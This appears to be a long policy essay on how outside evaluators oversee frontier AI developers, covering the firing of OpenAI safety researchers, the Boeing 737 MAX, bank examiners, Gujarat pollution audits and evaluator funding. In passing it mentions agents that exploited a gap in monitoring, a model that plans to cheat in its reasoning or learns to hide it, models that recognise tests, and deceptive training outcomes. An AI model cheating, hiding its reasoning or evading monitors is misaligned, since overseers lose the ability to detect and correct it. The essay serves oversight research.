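The fullest account is a *Wall Street Journal* report, republished by Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. That summer, Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, drafted a proposal that AI companies avoid designs that let models reason for longer without writing down their steps. Balesni posted a link to it in an internal OpenAI channel whose members included the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. By August, Balesni and others had written a similar proposal. He says that OpenAI authorised him to discuss it with Greenblatt and that he removed company secrets from it before sharing it.

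METR had also contracted Greenblatt to help read the agents' logs for the Hugging Face investigation. Korbak says he communicated with Greenblatt on OpenAI's internal Slack and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. OpenAI's managers and staff disagreed about how much METR should see. Mia Glaese, the vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep the company's intellectual property from outsiders. Korbak, the company's contact for the evaluators, also advocated for them internally, arguing that METR wouldn't get enough access.

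On 1 September the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that made the model more capable but its reasoning less visible. OpenAI began looking for the source. Its security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones, and found that some had set their Signal chats with Greenblatt to delete messages automatically. A week later, OpenAI called the three to separate meetings at the same hour and fired them. Greenblatt denies leaking any confidential information to The Information.

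OpenAI said it fired the three because they had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It added that its investigation had found a significant breach of trust beyond anything in the researchers' public letter, and that it had not fired them for raising safety concerns, according to a statement reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). It told NPR that they had broken its policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). A spokeswoman told the *Journal* that OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the firings.

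Korbak and Balesni link their dismissals from OpenAI to their contact with outsiders. Korbak says the company told him it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR, but gave him no details and nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote. He believes the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni says OpenAI told him he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as an accusation of leaking intellectual property.

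Wang gives a different account. She says OpenAI told her it was firing her for repeatedly accessing an executive's email. She had needed the access for earlier work, had asked the company to remove it nearly a year before, and had reported that she opened a sensitive message by mistake. OpenAI's spokeswoman said the company had no problem with the access itself. All three researchers deny ever sharing OpenAI's confidential information outside the company.

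In a letter published on 8 October, they urged OpenAI to keep its promise of embedded evaluators and to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations, "so that no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are". OpenAI said it strongly agreed with their recommendations. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, Mowshowitz points out that the company would have said this whether or not it meant it. He treats clear rules for staff as an early test.

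Few details have become public since. OpenAI has referred to a "pattern of misconduct" without publishing details of the alleged violations, as The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* noted. On 29 October, twenty House Democrats asked the company what the three had shared, with whom, and why that was grounds for dismissal. They requested answers by 13 November, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*. One of Korbak's fears was that OpenAI would use the firings as a pretext to pull back from METR. So far it has not, and on 16 November it announced further work with METR, which had by then hired Greenblatt.

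Outsiders can't tell from this who is right. OpenAI may have evidence that it can't publish for legal reasons, and the researchers can't use deleted messages to show what they said. But both sides agree that Korbak used Signal to talk to someone working for METR, and that OpenAI had not approved the app. Written rules about channels and subjects, issued before the investigation began, would have settled whether that was allowed.

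A recorded channel would have protected Korbak as well as OpenAI, because he could have pointed to what he wrote. But an engineer won't report a manager's failings over a channel the manager's employer can read. Developers probably need to approve both a recorded channel for technical exchanges and a private one for concerns.

Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to talk to third parties. This is second-hand evidence from someone in dispute with the company, and nobody has published a survey of OpenAI's staff. But their caution would be understandable, because an engineer deciding whether to answer an evaluator's awkward question doesn't know what Korbak did wrong, if anything, and so can't be sure of avoiding it.

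Evaluators particularly need to hear from employees who have warned their company without result. The lawmakers' letter, citing *The New York Times*, said two OpenAI employees had told executives months before the Hugging Face break-in that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models in testing. According to Constantin, the executives replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. An outside evaluator who could talk privately with those two employees might have learned of the gap in monitoring before the agents used it.

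### Boeing's engineers and their regulator

No published study has tested whether a liaison or direct contact leads AI developers to make more corrections. Aviation offers a comparable case. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, has long let manufacturers' engineers approve parts of an aircraft on its behalf. The FAA once appointed these engineers itself, and they dealt directly with its specialists. In 2009 Boeing moved to Organization Designation Authorization, under which the company chose the engineers and its managers handled their contact with the FAA.

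Boeing developed the 737 MAX under this system. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people, after flight-control software known as MCAS repeatedly pushed their noses down. The House transportation committee's final report, *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), found that some of the engineers with delegated authority knew about a 2012 simulator session but did not tell the FAA. In that session, a test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and judged the outcome catastrophic.

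The committee also published results from a survey that Boeing had carried out among these engineers in November 2016. Of those who replied, 39 per cent perceived undue pressure, and 29 per cent were worried about the consequences if they reported it. In 2021 the FAA questioned 32 of these engineers, and about a third described pressure or obstacles to being open with the regulator. The surveys show that many people in a role created to serve the regulator felt pressured or constrained by their employer. But they covered only one company, and neither compared these engineers with those under the older system, so they can't show that the loss of direct contact caused the pressure.

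Boeing dealt directly with the FAA, but different groups there received different information about MCAS. In a 2021 agreement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had misled the FAA group that decides how much training pilots need, by concealing that MCAS could operate over a much wider range of conditions than the group believed. The group then left MCAS out of its report. A jury acquitted one of the two pilots of fraud in 2022. Other Boeing employees had told the FAA officials responsible for the aircraft's design about the wider range. An FAA official responsible for following MCAS across both groups could have noticed the discrepancy by comparing what each had been told.

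After the crashes, an international panel of regulators recommended in 2019 that Boeing's delegated engineers be able to speak openly with FAA engineers without fear of punishment. The following year, Congress barred companies by law from stopping such conversations. In 2024, an expert panel appointed by the FAA found that Boeing's reorganisation of the unit had reduced but not removed opportunities for retaliation, since managers could still retaliate through pay and layoff rankings.

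By then, Boeing's engineers had a legal right to speak to their overseer, and the panel still thought they were exposed. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to METR, but that encouragement would protect them less than a legal right if the company changed its mind. But most of them can answer METR's questions without approving anything on METR's behalf, so talking to METR seldom delays a product the way a refused signature could at Boeing.

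### What goes when a person leaves

Banks and lobbying firms depend heavily on personal contacts, and researchers have measured what happens when a contact is lost. Drexler and Schoar (2014), in *Do Relationships Matter?*, studied small borrowers at a Chilean bank whose loan officers went on leave or left their jobs. A loan officer often knows things about a borrower that no form records, such as whether a bad month was the borrower's fault. An officer's illness is unrelated to how well a particular borrower is doing, so changes after the officer's absence probably result from the lost contact.

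Borrowers whose loan officers were away were less likely to get new loans from the bank. They were also more likely to apply to other banks and to miss payments or default. These effects were smaller when a handover was likely, either because the bank could see the absence coming, as with maternity leave, or because the officer had reason to pass on what he or she knew, as with voluntary resignations.

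OpenAI dismissed Korbak without one. By his account, a security guard took his badge and walked him out of the building. He was the person at OpenAI who knew what METR had asked for, what it had received and which requests were still open. METR had already published its report, which reduced the harm, but a dismissal during the investigation could have delayed METR by weeks. A developer that has to remove a contact suddenly can limit the disruption if a second employee has attended the meetings and can read the correspondence.

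Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen (2012), in *Revolving Door Lobbyists*, studied American lobbyists who had once worked for a senator. When that senator left office, the revenue the lobbyists generated immediately fell by 24 per cent and did not recover. The drop was larger when the senator had been senior or had sat on powerful committees. The lobbyists still knew as much about the issues and how Congress works, so clients had evidently been paying partly for access to one person.

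Revenue shows how much clients valued the lobbyists' access, but doesn't prove that the lobbyists changed any laws. For an evaluator, the equivalent loss would be the departure of the one executive who reads the reports and asks engineers about them. The evaluator would be just as skilled but might get much less done. Evaluators would lose less if their findings went to several managers in a form that a newcomer could follow.

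A second contact helps most when the two are unlikely to leave together. If each employee has a 20 per cent chance of leaving in a given year, an evaluator with one contact has a 20 per cent chance of losing it, while an evaluator with two has a 4 per cent chance of losing both, provided they leave for unrelated reasons. But departures can be linked, as they were at OpenAI. Two of the three researchers fired on 1 October had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, according to KJZZ, so if METR had relied on those two, it would have lost both the same afternoon. A second contact in another team, under another manager, would be safer.

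## Working alongside other overseers

An evaluator who loses a contact at a developer may still learn from another overseer what that contact knew. An overseer is any person or body that checks a developer's safety, and the largest developers now have many. An embedded evaluator at OpenAI shares the work with rival evaluators, two government institutes, a European regulator, American legislators and the company's board, but few of them can make the company do anything.

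### What each overseer can compel

Other outside evaluators, such as Apollo or SecureBio, have only the rights their contracts give them. Two government institutes also test frontier models by agreement with the developers. The UK AI Security Institute is part of Britain's technology ministry, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the US Commerce Department. No statute lets either institute demand a model or delay a release.

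They can still get problems fixed. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that CAISI had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user, and that OpenAI had fixed them within one business day. This was an easy case because companies want to fix flaws that attackers could use, and their engineers can tell when a fix works.

The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, has much stronger powers. Since August 2026, the EU's AI Act has let it demand documents, test a model itself or through experts it appoints, and require a developer to reduce a serious risk or withdraw the model from the European market. But the office has to know what to ask for, and an embedded evaluator is far more likely than one of its officials to hear that a particular test went badly.

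In October, twenty House Democrats asked OpenAI why it had dismissed three researchers, but they could not compel it to answer. Democrats have since won both chambers of Congress (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*), and from January their committee chairs can issue subpoenas. Senator Ed Markey expects them to issue a great many.

| Overseer | What it can obtain | What it can impose |
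|---|---|---|
| Other outside evaluators | What their contracts allow | Nothing |
| UK AI Security Institute and CAISI | Models and information that developers agree to share | Nothing |
| EU AI Office | Documents, and access to models for testing | Changes, withdrawal from the EU market, fines |
| State of California, under its law SB 53 | Published safety frameworks and reports of serious incidents | Financial penalties, through the courts |
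| Congressional committees | Documents and testimony, by subpoena | No direct change to a model |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Internal reports and briefings | A delay to a release |

The overseers who see a developer's daily work most closely tend to have the least power over it. Whether the developer acts on an evaluator's finding may therefore depend on the finding reaching someone who has that power.

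### Auditors that the law would require

American lawmakers have proposed a different kind of overseer, an outside auditor that a developer must hire.

Illinois lawmakers passed a frontier safety bill, SB 315, before the first draft of a comparable federal bill appeared in June 2026, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Two California bills from 2025 took a less direct approach. As introduced, SB 813 would have let the state's attorney general approve private bodies to certify developers, and would have given certified developers some protection in court. AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with the state and meet standards of conduct. Neither version would have required developers to hire an auditor. Both bills belonged to a legislative session that ended in November 2026, and any bill that had not become law by then lapsed.

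Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced a more demanding federal bill in July. The first tier of the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) covers developers that have had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. These developers would have to hire an outside auditor every year to check whether they follow their own published safety frameworks. The auditor could have no financial interest in the developer, and its fee couldn't depend on the result.

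Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending would also have to hire a verifier licensed by the Commerce Department. The verifier would judge whether the developer's framework and safeguards are good enough, so a company could fail even if it followed its own rules. The review would include models used only inside the company. The verifier would have a right of access to unredacted records, staff and systems, and would have to describe any important limits on that access.

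At least every six months, the verifier would send its report to the company and a Commerce Department official at the same time. METR dropped many objections from its first review of an Anthropic risk report before publication, some because Anthropic had answered them privately. With simultaneous reporting, the regulator would see the objections before the company could persuade the verifier to drop any. The regulator would also see the mistaken ones, so a careful verifier would put its questions to the company before filing. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends giving companies a structured chance to correct factual errors without letting them influence the conclusions.

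None of this is close to happening. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* lists the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Lau and colleagues report that Trahan is rewriting it and may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not yet agreed to the changes. The new version would add audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. This Congress ends in early January, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce the bill. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that OpenAI supports mandatory outside audits, but the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) warns that divided government makes the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

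Even if the bill passed quickly, the first verifier's report might not come until the middle of 2029. If the July text became law on 1 July 2027, the Commerce Department would have until late December to write the licensing rules. The largest developers would then have a year from the first suitable licence to retain a verifier, and the first report could come six months after that.

State rules could fill that gap unless the federal law removes them first. The July text would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in areas including outside audits, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, in a statement carried by Capitol Releases, asked Congress not to override state laws until their federal replacements are ready. Trahan's revision, which she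 summarised on 19 November, would let stricter state laws stand.

### What overseers gain by working together

Overseers can divide a large job. In November 2024 the British institute and CAISI's predecessor published joint tests of a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and in December they did the same for OpenAI's o1. The developer deals with one coordinated exercise, and each institute can concentrate on what it does best. Brundage and colleagues would let individual audits specialise as long as the audits together cover the whole company. They warn that an evaluator who tests one component in isolation may draw the wrong conclusion about the company's overall risk.

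An agreed list of priorities could also make findings harder to put off. If Apollo, METR and Transluce each ask OpenAI's monitoring team for a dozen changes, the team can start with the easiest and truthfully tell all three that it is acting on their findings. If the three agreed on a single list ranked by seriousness, the team would have to explain why it had left the first item until last.

The evaluators would have to agree on the order, though, and the least worried of them might keep an important item low on the list. The FRONTIER Act deals with part of this problem by making one body responsible. A licensed verifier could subcontract specialised work, such as testing a model's knowledge of biology, but would remain fully responsible for the assessment and the report, including anything a subcontractor's work caused the report to leave out.

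An evaluator who knows what to ask can also guide a regulator who has the power to demand an answer. For example, METR could publish its judgement that Anthropic's risk report understated the speed-up in research, but not the confidential figures behind it. The AI Office could use METR's review to decide which internal figures to request from Anthropic. If METR had put its conclusion only in a confidential letter to Anthropic, the AI Office might never have known to request them.

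Developers may become more guarded if they think every conversation with an evaluator could reach a regulator. An engineer might speak freely to METR about a failed safeguard but say nothing to an official who can fine the company. Evaluators could pass on the finding without the conversation that led to it. That protects the engineer, but the regulator then has to establish the facts again.

### Contradictory requests and shared blind spots

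Overseers who work separately can make incompatible requests. For example, one evaluator might see a model planning to cheat in its written reasoning and ask the developer to penalise such reasoning during training. Another evaluator, who relies on the same reasoning to catch misbehaviour, might object that the penalty may teach the model to cheat without writing it down. Both requests are sensible, but a manager who receives them in different weeks from different people may act on neither, and can justify this by pointing to the conflict between them.

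Legislators cause the same trouble. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Matt Schruers, head of a trade association for technology companies, points to laws that require websites to verify users' ages while restricting the personal information they could use to do it. He wants one national standard. The contradiction is real, though his members would also find a single weak standard cheaper than several strong ones. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, opposed a proposal to suspend state AI rules for three years because "three years is a lifetime in AI".

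Agreement among overseers can be misleading too. If each of n overseers independently has a chance d of noticing a flaw, the chance that at least one of them notices is

1 − (1 − d)^n

With d at 30 per cent, one overseer notices the flaw 30 per cent of the time, and at least one of five notices it 83 per cent of the time. This assumes that they look in different ways. Suppose instead that they all use similar methods, which can't detect 40 per cent of flaws, and that each notices half of the rest. Each still notices 30 per cent of flaws, so their individual records would look the same. But five of them together find only 58 per cent, and adding more overseers like them could not raise that above 60 per cent.

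Evaluators of frontier models share methods. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* reports that in July 2025 the UK AI Security Institute criticised many of the field's tests for scheming, saying they relied on anecdotes and lacked hypotheses and control conditions. The institute compared them to 1970s studies that claimed, on similarly thin evidence, that chimpanzees had learned sign language. Researchers who run these tests replied that pushing a model to extremes shows what it can do, even if it would seldom behave that way in ordinary use.

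That criticism concerned exaggerated alarms, but weak methods can just as easily give false reassurance. If three evaluators all use artificial scenarios and the model recognises that they are tests, three good results give little more assurance than one. A new overseer would add more by using a different method, such as reading records of the model's real work inside the company, than by repeating the scenarios.

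### Leaving the hard message to someone else

Some findings are obvious but unpleasant to deliver. Suppose five overseers all know that a developer's new model should not launch as planned. Whoever tells the chief executive may lose goodwill and perhaps not be invited back. If one does, all five get what they want, so each has a reason to wait for the others.

The sociologist Andreas Diekmann analysed this situation in *Volunteer's Dilemma* (1985). Suppose every overseer gains 1 if at least one of them speaks, and each one who speaks loses r. An overseer who speaks gets 1 − r for certain, while one who stays silent gets 1 if somebody else speaks and 0 if nobody does.

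Suppose each overseer stays silent with the same probability q. The chance that the other n − 1 all stay silent is q^(n−1), so silence is worth 1 − q^(n−1) on average. People choose at random between two options only if neither is better than the other, which means that

1 − r = 1 − q^(n−1), and therefore q = r^(1/(n−1))

In the symmetric mixed equilibrium, every overseer stays silent with the same probability, q, and none would gain by changing it alone. The chance that all n stay silent is then q^n, or r^(n/(n−1)). If the downside of speaking is a fifth of its benefit (r = 0.2), two overseers each stay silent 20 per cent of the time, and both do so 4 per cent of the time. With five overseers, each stays silent 67 per cent of the time, and all five do so about 13 per cent of the time.

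More overseers therefore notice more flaws but may be slower to speak about them. To see which effect is larger, suppose that whoever notices a flaw shows the evidence to all the others before anyone approaches the company. Multiplying the chance that somebody notices the flaw by the chance that somebody then speaks gives the chance that the company hears about it:

| | One overseer | Two overseers | Five overseers |
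|---|---|---|---|
| Obscure flaw, which each notices 30% of the time | 30% | 49% | 72% |
| Obvious flaw, which each notices 90% of the time | 90% | 95% | 87% |

Additional overseers are well worth having when a flaw is obscure. But when it is obvious, five overseers are less likely to raise it than two, and slightly less likely than one, because a lone overseer has nobody to wait for and always speaks up.

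Experiments support only half of Diekmann's prediction. *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma* (Goeree, Holt and Smith, 2017) found that people in larger groups were less likely to volunteer, as the theory predicts. But groups in which nobody volunteered became rarer as group size increased, because individuals held back less than the theory predicts. Overseers who depend on a developer for access might hold back more than these participants, who were strangers playing for small sums. But overseers can also agree among themselves who will speak, which the model doesn't allow, so they might hold back less.

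The best remedy is probably to agree in advance who will object. If everyone knows that METR will deliver any objection to a launch, the others don't have to wonder who will. Each overseer could also send its own written view before learning what the rest think. An executive may need to hear a hard message three times before believing it, in which case hearing it from one overseer isn't enough.

The FRONTIER Act would address the problem by penalising silence. If a developer's safeguards turned out to be inadequate, the Commerce Department would have to revoke the verifier's licence unless the verifier showed that it had reported the weakness and recommended an adequate correction, and that the developer had failed to make it. In Diekmann's model, if each overseer suffers an additional loss as large as the original benefit whenever nobody speaks, the effect is the same as halving r to 0.1.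 The chance that all five stay silent then falls from 13 per cent to about 6 per cent.

It could also lead verifiers to report too much. A verifier afraid of losing its licence might list every weakness it can imagine, so that its report covers whatever later goes wrong. The developer would then have to find the few serious items among many precautionary ones. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes this kind of verification, supports the bill but wants the government to have more ways to make companies close gaps before a catastrophe is imminent. If the government could act on individual findings, verifiers might have more reason to rank them honestly, since officials would soon notice which verifiers exaggerated minor problems.

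### Federal and state examiners at the same banks

A company with several overseers can quote the most lenient one. Overseers' leniency can only be compared using their reports on the same company, because a report may be critical either because the overseer is strict or because the company is badly run.

American banking offers that comparison. State and federal examiners take turns inspecting many state-chartered banks, on a timetable set by law. Both groups apply the same rules and rate the bank from 1 (best) to 5. In *Inconsistent Regulators* (2014), Sumit Agarwal, David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi compared the ratings that the two groups gave each bank. Because the examiners rotated while the bank stayed the same, rating differences that followed the timetable had to come mainly from the examiners.

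Federal examiners downgraded banks almost twice as often as state examiners. State examiners then partly reversed these downgrades by upgrading banks more often. Under federal examiners, banks also reported worse loans and lower profits, and held more capital in proportion to their risks.

Where states were especially lenient compared with the federal agencies, more banks failed, and fewer repaid the money that the government had lent them in the financial crisis. That suggests at least some of the leniency was a mistake, although state examiners might have understood local businesses better. Agarwal and colleagues trace the leniency partly to state examiners' greater concern for the local economy and partly to differences in resources. They found no sign that state examiners were going easy on banks in the hope of being hired by them.

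Nobody could yet run such a study on AI evaluators, because there are too few developers and each evaluator has a different task. But developers could make the comparison possible by giving evaluators the same task. If Apollo and METR alternated every three months in judging the same monitoring system at OpenAI, readers would learn after two years whether one was consistently easier to satisfy. OpenAI would also find it harder to satisfy only the easier one, because the other would return within months.

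The bank study also shows a drawback of rotation. After one examiner downgrades a bank, the next may upgrade it even if it hasn't improved much, so managers can learn to wait instead of fixing problems. If the two evaluators kept a shared record of open problems, the second couldn't close an item without saying what had changed since the first raised it.

### Walls between evaluators

Overseers have to talk to each other to keep shared records and joint lists, but often they are not allowed to. The strictest barrier that Clubic reports separates METR's embedded staff at Anthropic from their METR colleagues on other Anthropic projects.

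METR already restricted how its own staff shared information with each other. It says that under its confidentiality policy, staff use an unreleased model's codename even when everyone in the conversation knows which model it is. Staff may not make sweeping comments about a developer based on private information. METR also warns them against confirming that they don't have access to something, because a series of such denials would reveal what they do have.

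These rules make it easier for a developer to give METR access. Suppose each person who knows a secret has a 1 per cent chance of letting it slip in a given year. The chance of a leak that year is about 6 per cent if six people know, and about 26 per cent if thirty do. A developer that had to assume thirty people would know its secrets would probably show METR less, or insist on choosing what METR looked at.

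An information barrier between two teams can also protect the quality of their work. If both conclude that a safeguard fails without seeing each other's work, the second finding confirms the first. A team that had read the other's draft might only have followed it.

The drawback is that nobody may combine the teams' findings. Suppose METR has one team at Anthropic and another at OpenAI, and that a training method common to both companies has a 10 per cent chance of making models deceptive. Each team sees something odd that is five times as likely if the method makes models deceptive as if it doesn't. Either observation alone raises the probability from 10 to about 36 per cent, and a cautious team might wait for more evidence. If the observations are independent, the two together raise it to about 74 per cent. Both teams could therefore follow their rules and still not report a danger that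 METR as a whole had good reason to report.

The wall at Anthropic could also lead METR to publish a review that some of its own employees know to be wrong. METR reviews Anthropic's risk reports, largely from what the company sends it. If Anthropic reports that a monitor worked throughout the summer, METR's reviewers might accept the claim while its embedded staff know that the monitor was off for two days. One embedded team member could read each review before publication and ask for a delay, but the reviewers would learn from the request alone that something was wrong.

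Developers could loosen the confidentiality restrictions between evaluators without removing them. Brundage and colleagues suggest sharing the most sensitive information with only part of an auditing team, on the company's premises and under a strict non-disclosure agreement. The same method would work between evaluators. Apollo and METR could each name one person, and OpenAI could permit those two to compare findings each month and tell their teams only which problems deserve another look. Comparing findings from two rival developers would be harder, since both would have to trust the same person.

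A company's board is a natural place to combine findings about that company alone, because any trade secrets in them already belong to the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend that boards and executives receive the full, unredacted audit reports, and that regulators sometimes do as well. If Apollo and METR, like Transluce, gave their complete findings to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, the committee would have evidence that none of the three could lawfully assemble alone. Its part-time members would need someone on staff with the technical knowledge to compare the three reports.

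## Pay, selection and familiarity

An evaluator who understands a problem and can report it to a board committee may still understate it. This can happen through capture, in which an overseer drifts towards the interests or outlook of the organisation it oversees, usually without bribery. A harsh report puts the evaluator's next fee at risk if the developer pays for the work, or the next invitation if the developer doesn't pay but decides which evaluators to admit. Even an evaluator with neither concern may adopt the outlook of the developer's staff after months of sharing their office, or may hope to get a job there.

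Fixing one of these problems can leave the others in place. Evaluators paid by a charity instead of the developer can still become friends with the developer's staff, and moving evaluators to a new company every year doesn't change who pays them.

### Factories that hired their own auditors

The best evidence on pay and selection comes from industrial pollution audits in India. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues describe a two-year experiment they ran with the pollution regulator in the state of Gujarat. Since 1996, the state had required plants with high pollution potential to hire a certified auditor, who visited three times a year, measured emissions and reported to the plant and the regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

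The rules let the regulator strike off auditors who filed false reports, and barred firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row. But plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees to carry out. Evidently, some auditors weren't taking all the measurements.

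The experiment covered all 473 plants in two industrial regions that had to hire a private auditor. The researchers chose about half of them at random and changed four things:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- They paid the auditors from a central pool at a flat rate of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover an honest audit and leave a small profit.
- They sent engineers from independent colleges to repeat a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings, unannounced and typically about ten days later.
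- In the second year, they paid auditors according to how closely their readings matched the repeats, from 35,000 rupees for the least accurate quarter to 52,500 for the most accurate half.

The remaining plants went on hiring their own auditors. Towards the end of the second year the researchers had engineers repeat readings at some of those plants too, without warning the auditors, so they could compare what auditors reported under each system with what was coming out of the pipes and chimneys. The approximate results across all pollutants were:

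| | Plants that hired their own auditor | Plants in the reformed scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the legal limit, according to the auditor | 85% | 67% |
| Readings within the legal limit, according to the repeat | 56% | 62% |
| Gap | 29 points | 5 points |

The reforms therefore removed about 80 per cent of the false reports of compliance. The figures for airborne dust and soot show how auditors had been cheating. Auditors hired by the plants themselves reported 93 per cent of readings within the limit and 73 per cent in a narrow band just below it, where a plant passes without looking suspiciously clean. When the measurements were repeated, 59 per cent were over the limit.

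The result holds even if more honest firms volunteered for the reformed scheme. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's reports under the two systems and found that the same firm reported higher pollution at plants it had been assigned to than at plants that had hired it.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the reformed scheme, and the dirtiest plants had made most of the cuts. Those plants faced the greatest risk, because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off water or electricity to about a tenth of the plants at least once. AI developers currently risk much less if they ignore a truthful evaluator.

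Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes together, so the experiment can't show which mattered most. They argue that each depends on the others. Without repeat measurements, an auditor could take both the higher fee and a bribe. If plants could still choose their auditors, those known for leniency would still win business, whatever the checks found. Random assignment achieves little if the fee doesn't cover the cost of honest work. Some evidence from outside the randomised comparison suggests that paying for accuracy helped on its own. A developer that copied only the central pool couldn't cite the experiment as proof that its evaluators were independent.

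The repeat visits probably deterred auditors more than a 20 per cent rate suggests. If the checks are independent and an auditor invents figures at ten plants, there is an 89 per cent chance (1 − 0.8^10) that engineers will check at least one of them.

AI evaluators could adopt this where their work is repeatable. A second team could rerun a fifth of the attacks that an evaluator made on a developer's monitoring software and see whether the results matched. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Irene Solaiman, the policy chief at Hugging Face, said evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. But many of the findings a developer most needs to hear are judgements, such as whether a risk is "very low" or merely "low", and a second team can't check those by repeating a measurement.

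### Who pays for embedded evaluation

Accenture's work at Anthropic resembles the old system in Gujarat because the company under review chose the evaluator and pays it. When Anthropic announced the partnership on 18 September 2026, it said it would fund Accenture directly because the work was important and urgent. It also said that in the long term "funding should come from pooled or government sources", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in the effort over five years.

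Accenture also earns money by helping other businesses use Anthropic's models. The previous December, Anthropic (2025) had announced a joint Accenture Anthropic Business Group and plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff on Claude. If Faculty, the Accenture business leading the evaluation, reported that Claude was dangerous, it would damage a product its parent company helps to sell. Paying Faculty from public funds wouldn't remove that conflict. When NPR asked about the conflict, Anthropic didn't respond, and Accenture pointed to press releases that didn't mention it.

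Accenture is a very large company with many other clients, so it could probably survive losing Anthropic's business, and the people who sell Claude projects work in a different part of the firm from Faculty. These facts make a deliberately false report unlikely, but they are less reassuring about smaller decisions, such as whether to spend another fortnight on a worrying result when colleagues are about to sign a large contract based on the model.

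On the day of the Accenture announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published an open letter calling for embedded evaluators to be "meaningfully independent". They set three minimum conditions for an evaluator's organisation: frontier developers should not own or govern it, it should have no other significant commercial business with them, and it should accept no payment or reward that depends on what it finds. Accenture appears to fail the second condition, and Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* also points out the mismatch.

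Anthropic's direct funding may be compatible with the letter, however, because the signatories objected to payment that depends on the findings, not to all payment by developers. A flat fee avoids this problem for the current assessment, but an evaluator who expects to negotiate another contract next year may reasonably suspect that the findings will affect it. A long contract that the developer couldn't cancel would address the signatories' objection better than a series of short ones at the same price.

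Some evaluators refuse developers' money altogether. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute's (AVERI) policy is to take no cash from frontier developers or their executives. Its head, Miles Brundage, said it "didn't take any compensation" for an audit of Google DeepMind, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). METR relies mainly on donations and can't accept any made by employees of frontier developers or at their direction. It also has a small contract to give technical help to the EU's AI Office.

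Developers do, however, give METR large amounts of free use of their models, which it relies on for research and engineering as well as evaluations. METR has disclosed that this free use, together with its work on unreleased models, gives it an incentive to keep "a cordial relationship with AI companies", NPR reports.

Of these two benefits, access to unreleased models is probably harder to give up. METR has raised enough money to buy a good deal of computing if a developer stopped supplying it free, but money can't get it access to a model that the developer refuses to show. Outsiders who want to know whether the incentive matters would need to look beyond METR's published conclusions, which others can dispute, because it could also affect decisions that leave little trace, such as dropping a request for a document or not proposing a project.

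Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that frontier developers pay into a common AI Assessment Fund, because philanthropy is too unpredictable and too small to support the whole field. The fund would be the nearest equivalent to Gujarat's central pool. It would have to assign the evaluators as well as pay them, because otherwise a developer could still choose the most lenient one.

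Assigning evaluators at random would be harder than in Gujarat, where dozens of firms could do the work. According to Business Standard, METR's founder, Beth Barnes, has said that a lack of suitable people, rather than money, limited its growth. Still, a fund could choose at random between two or three qualified organisations for each assessment and pay another to repeat part of it.

### Invitations that a developer can withhold

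An evaluator that takes no money from a developer still needs the developer to give it access. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the nonprofit AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power" and can almost dictate terms, leaving evaluators to decide only which terms they have too much dignity to accept. He thinks the law will have to require outside evaluation and specify how extensive it should be.

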